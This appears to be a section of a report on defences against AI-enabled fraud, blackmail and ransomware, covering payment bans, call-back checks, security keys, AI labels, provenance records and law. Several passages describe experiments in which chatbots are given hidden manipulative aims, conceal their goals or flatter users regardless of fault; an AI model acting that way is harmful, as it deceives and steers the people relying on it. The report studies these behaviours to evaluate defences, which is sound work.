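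The ban is meant to deter criminals from attacking essential services, but the government won't publish a full list of the infrastructure operators it covers. A spokesperson didn't respond when Martin asked how it would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim may pay. Suppose the ban covers a tenth of a gang's victims and they all obey it. If 23% of victims paid before, 20.7% would pay afterwards, so a gang that attacks whoever is easiest to break into would have little reason to change its targets. But gangs can easily recognise schools and hospitals, so the ban might deter some attacks on those. RUSI's *UK moves forward with plans for mandatory reporting of ransomware attacks* (2025) reports that Jamie MacColl, a researcher at the think tank, was sceptical even so.

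Several American states restrict ransomware payments by public bodies. North Carolina and Florida were the first to ban them, according to The Record's *An inside look into states’ efforts to ban gov’t ransomware payments* (2022). North Carolina's ban covers the whole public sector, while Florida's leaves out schools and universities, StateScoop reports. North Carolina also forbids public bodies to communicate with the attacker, and Tennessee has its own restrictions, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Dear Mary* (2024). Under Ohio's milder rule, in force since September 2025, a local government may pay only if its legislative body passes a resolution explaining why payment is in its best interest, according to *Ohio law to require local governments to formally approve ransomware payments* (2025).

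*Roadmap to Potential Prohibition of Ransomware Payments* (Daniel, Davis and colleagues, 2024) found no clear decrease in attacks where governments had banned themselves from paying ransoms, but it gives no figures. Cybersecurity Dive reports that these places include Florida and North Carolina. Attacks might have risen faster without the bans, so a fair test would compare these states with similar ones that had no ban. A ban can help in other ways. A North Carolina official told Government Technology that ruling out negotiation lets victims concentrate on restoring their services.

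Daniel and colleagues, who co-chair an industry and government task force on ransomware, oppose a general ban on ransom payments for now. They argue that many organisations still aren't prepared well enough to recover without paying, and that some would pay secretly, which would hide the crime from investigators. Exemptions also cause problems, because criminals will attack exempt organisations if they know which ones they are, and few victims will wait for a waiver if they have to apply for one. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the British plan will have "national security exemptions".

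None of these bans would help someone being blackmailed over an affair. It is also unclear whether the British ban would cover the GTG-2002 operator, who stole files without encrypting them. The Cabinet Office describes ransomware as malicious software that encrypts or steals data, so that may depend on the bill's wording.

### Checking through a second channel

In early 2024 a finance worker at the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering company, joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were fakes, and the worker sent the fraudsters about $25 million. Calling the real officer on a number from the company directory would probably have exposed the fraud. That summer an executive at Ferrari got a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive. The executive asked the caller which book the chief executive had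 recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

A call-back works because the attacker controls only the channel they used to make contact, so it fails if the employee rings a number given in the suspicious message. Requiring two people to approve a payment similarly depends on the second check being independent of the first. If a fraudster can fool each person 10% of the time, two independent checks would let through one fraudulent payment in 100, but close to one in ten would get through if the second person simply trusts the first. These examples are single cases, and there are no good trials of how often such checks stop AI impersonators.

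The evidence on logins is better. Google's *How effective is basic account hygiene at preventing hijacking* (2019) reports that a code sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. Physical security keys stopped all attacks of both kinds. A key works only with the genuine website's address, so even an employee fooled by a message can't use it to log in to a fake site. Teaching people to spot phishing seems to do much less. In an eight-month experiment with about 19,500 staff at a Californian hospital system, training cut the rate at which people fell for test emails by less than two percentage points.

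### Do warnings and labels help?

Since 2 August 2026 the EU AI Act has required companies to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system. Such labels do little to reduce persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, which moved their opinions by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Telling people that an AI had written the message changed that effect by about 0.1 points, which could be chance, although nearly everyone believed the label.

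Some earlier experiments seem to conflict with this. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when told that an AI had written them. But people may call an argument weak and still shift their views towards its position.

The same gap appears with stronger warnings. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side whatever they had done. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. Those who saw the banner trusted the chatbot slightly less, but they were no less sure that they had been right and no more willing to make amends. The experiment could have missed a small benefit.

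Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do reduces its influence more than just labelling it as AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. The shift fell to 6.3 points when a card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal.

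The AI label may have failed because at least 98% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, thought they had talked with an AI anyway. A label might matter more in a romance fraud, where the victim believes the new friend is human, but a fraudster would leave it out. The fuller disclosure might protect people better in real life than it did in the experiment, because participants had to exchange at least two messages before they could leave.

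An interface called DISARM exposes manipulation during the conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. After its third reply, half of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked the replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and these participants could click on a tag to see the tactic and the aim it might serve.

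Participants moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction. They also trusted the chatbot much less, though their intention to follow its advice fell less. They carried on without resistance in about 40% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than one in 20.

DISARM identified each tactic by reading the plan the chatbot made before writing, which no victim of a fraudster could do. When the researchers tried to detect tactics from the text alone, their AI classifier agreed with human judges barely more often than chance, and the two judges agreed only moderately with each other. DISARM could therefore protect users of a chatbot whose operator cooperates, voluntarily or because the law requires it, but it couldn't yet protect someone texting with a criminal. The experiment also covered only one session, so the effect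 might fade as people get used to the warnings.

### Records of a file's origin

A camera or editing program can attach a record of where a file came from, which gives people an alternative to looking for signs of fakery. The main standard is C2PA, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others have developed since 2021. The device or program computes a fingerprint of the image, adds details such as how it was made or edited, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature and recompute the fingerprint, which won't match the one in the record if someone has altered the image.

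A valid provenance record shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the scene was real. Someone could photograph a fake on a screen with a camera that signs its photos. In 2025 Nikon withdrew its camera certificates after a user got one of its cameras to sign an image that originally had no provenance record.

A missing camera record proves even less, because most genuine photographs have none and taking a screenshot removes it. Suppose one image in ten is fake, no fakes carry a valid record and 5% of genuine images do. An image without a record then has a 10.5% chance of being fake, barely above the original 10%. If 95% of genuine images carried records, the chance would be 69%, still far from proof.

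An innocent person can't use C2PA to show that a blackmailer's unlabelled video is fake. C2PA is more useful to a known source. If a ministry signs every video it publishes, journalists have good reason to doubt an unsigned one attributed to it.

### What the law covers

Ordinary criminal law already covers most blackmail, whether a person or an AI wrote the threat. In England, blackmail means making an unwarranted demand with menaces to gain money or property, or to make someone else lose it, and the maximum sentence is 14 years. A political faction's demand for only a councillor's vote may fall outside this definition. If a foreign state is behind the threat, the National Security Act 2023 can apply, because it covers threats to damage someone's reputation. American federal law forbids sending such a threat across state or national borders to extort something of value, and the maximum sentence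 is two years.

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, or to threaten to publish them in order to coerce or extort. It covers fakes only if a reasonable person could not tell them from genuine images, so it leaves out cruder fakes that can still humiliate a victim and give extortionists leverage. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. That duty doesn't apply to email, and a victim's classmates can see an image long before the 48 hours are up.

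The EU AI Act regulates the tools as well as their use. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A chatbot that steers customers into ruinous investments could violate the ban on manipulation, but one that slips in a sentence about basic income probably wouldn't cause enough harm to violate it.

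The EU AI Act's ban on AI "nudification" apps and AI-made child sexual abuse material began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban may take the easiest tools away from people who would not look for others, but criminals can still run downloaded models.

These laws can apply to companies and offenders abroad. The AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce output used there, though not military or national security uses. English courts can try a blackmailer abroad whose demand arrived in England. But in practice, someone has to find the offender and hand them over. In 2023, Nigeria extradited two brothers to the United States whose sextortion of a 17-year-old boy in Michigan had led to his suicide, and a judge sentenced each of them to 17 and a half years in prison. Russia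 doesn't extradite its citizens, and the Cabinet Office says most of the gangs that attack Britain with ransomware are based there.

Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, making it illegal to pay them. Martin reports that the authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only in 2026. Victims also may not know who is behind a demand.

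### Which defences would survive better persuasion?

The table ranks the measures from strongest to weakest evidence that they work. It includes backups, which earlier sections covered.

| Measure | Best evidence that it works | If AI became more persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Security keys | Stopped every phishing attack in Google's research | Would still work |
| Exposing a chatbot's aim or tactics | Two randomised trials, with 50% and 78% less persuasion | Uncertain, and needs the operator's cooperation |
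| Backups | Firms that could restore everything paid far less often | Would still work, but not against publication |
| Call-backs and second approvals | Single cases, such as Ferrari | Would still work if staff can't skip them |
| Safe reporting and early disclosure | Single cases, such as Letterman | Would work if victims report before they comply |
| Removing intimate images | Wide use, but no count of threats defeated | Would still work |
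| Deleting data and limiting access | Reasoning about costs | Would still work |
| Origin records | No trial against blackmail | Would still work for files that carry them |
| Bans on payment | No clear fall in attacks in US states | Would still work on victims who obey |
| Labels that only identify AI | Trials found little or no effect | Would probably still fail |

Measures that don't depend on the target noticing anything wrong are the most likely to keep working as AI models become more persuasive. An accountant who fully believes a fake chief executive still can't send the money alone if the bank requires a second approval from someone who has checked the request independently. A warning leaves the decision with the person the attacker is talking to, and a more persuasive model might convince them to ignore it.

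Attackers can get around a strict rule by deceiving someone who is allowed to make exceptions to it. An attacker who can't get past a security key, for example, may ring the help desk, pose as an employee who has lost one and ask for a reset. In 2025 the chairman of the British retailer Marks & Spencer told MPs that hackers had got in through "sophisticated impersonation" involving another company. Help desks therefore need the same protection as payments, such as a call to the employee's manager before anyone resets a login.
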